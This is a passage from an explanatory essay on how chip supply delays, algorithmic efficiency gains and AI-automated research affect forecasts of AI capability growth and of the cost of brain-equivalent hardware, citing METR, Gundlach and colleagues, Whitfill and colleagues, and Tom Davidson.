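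A brief delay matters much less than slower growth. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, calculates that the one-month milestone would arrive 4.8 years later if horizons took twice as long to double, but only 0.6 years later if every system's horizon were halved once. A single 40-week wait for chips resembles the one-time halving, but if deliveries fall further behind every year, the effect resembles the slower doubling.

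Progress has since been faster than these forecasts. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported in November 2026 that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours. At that pace, they would reach one working month during 2027. Doubling times have almost halved without a matching jump in the growth of chip sales, which is some evidence against strict proportionality. It isn't conclusive, because the theory concerns the compute that developers use for research and training, while chip sales include every other use too.

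The usual reply to worries about hardware is that better software needs less hardware. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) studied the cost of running AI models on standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of achieving a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, the paper attributes about a threefold fall a year to better algorithms. At that rate, less than seven weeks of software progress offsets a 15% rise in hardware prices, and software becomes more than twice as efficient during a 40-week wait for chips.

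Better software doesn't necessarily reduce demand for hardware. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because developers used the savings to build larger models that reason for longer. And if Whitfill and colleagues are right that experiments limit algorithmic progress, a long hardware shortage would slow that progress too.

AI systems that do research could weaken that link. In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, AI speeds up AI research, so even partial automation leads to faster progress. In the extreme case, a "software-only singularity", AI systems would keep improving their own algorithms rapidly without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues assume no such singularity and say their forecasts hold only until one begins. In an appendix, they add research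 labour to their model, which reduces the influence of compute. If AI kept adding research labour while chip deliveries slowed, the delay would then be shorter than in their main forecast.

The threefold rate can't go directly into the affordability formula for a brain-equivalent machine, because it applies to language models, whose developers can change the design freely as long as the test score stays the same. A program that must store every synapse needs the same amount of memory however good its algorithms become. Software progress would bring the date forward only if it removed that need. If one accelerator were then enough, the buyer with $1 million could already afford a whole server.
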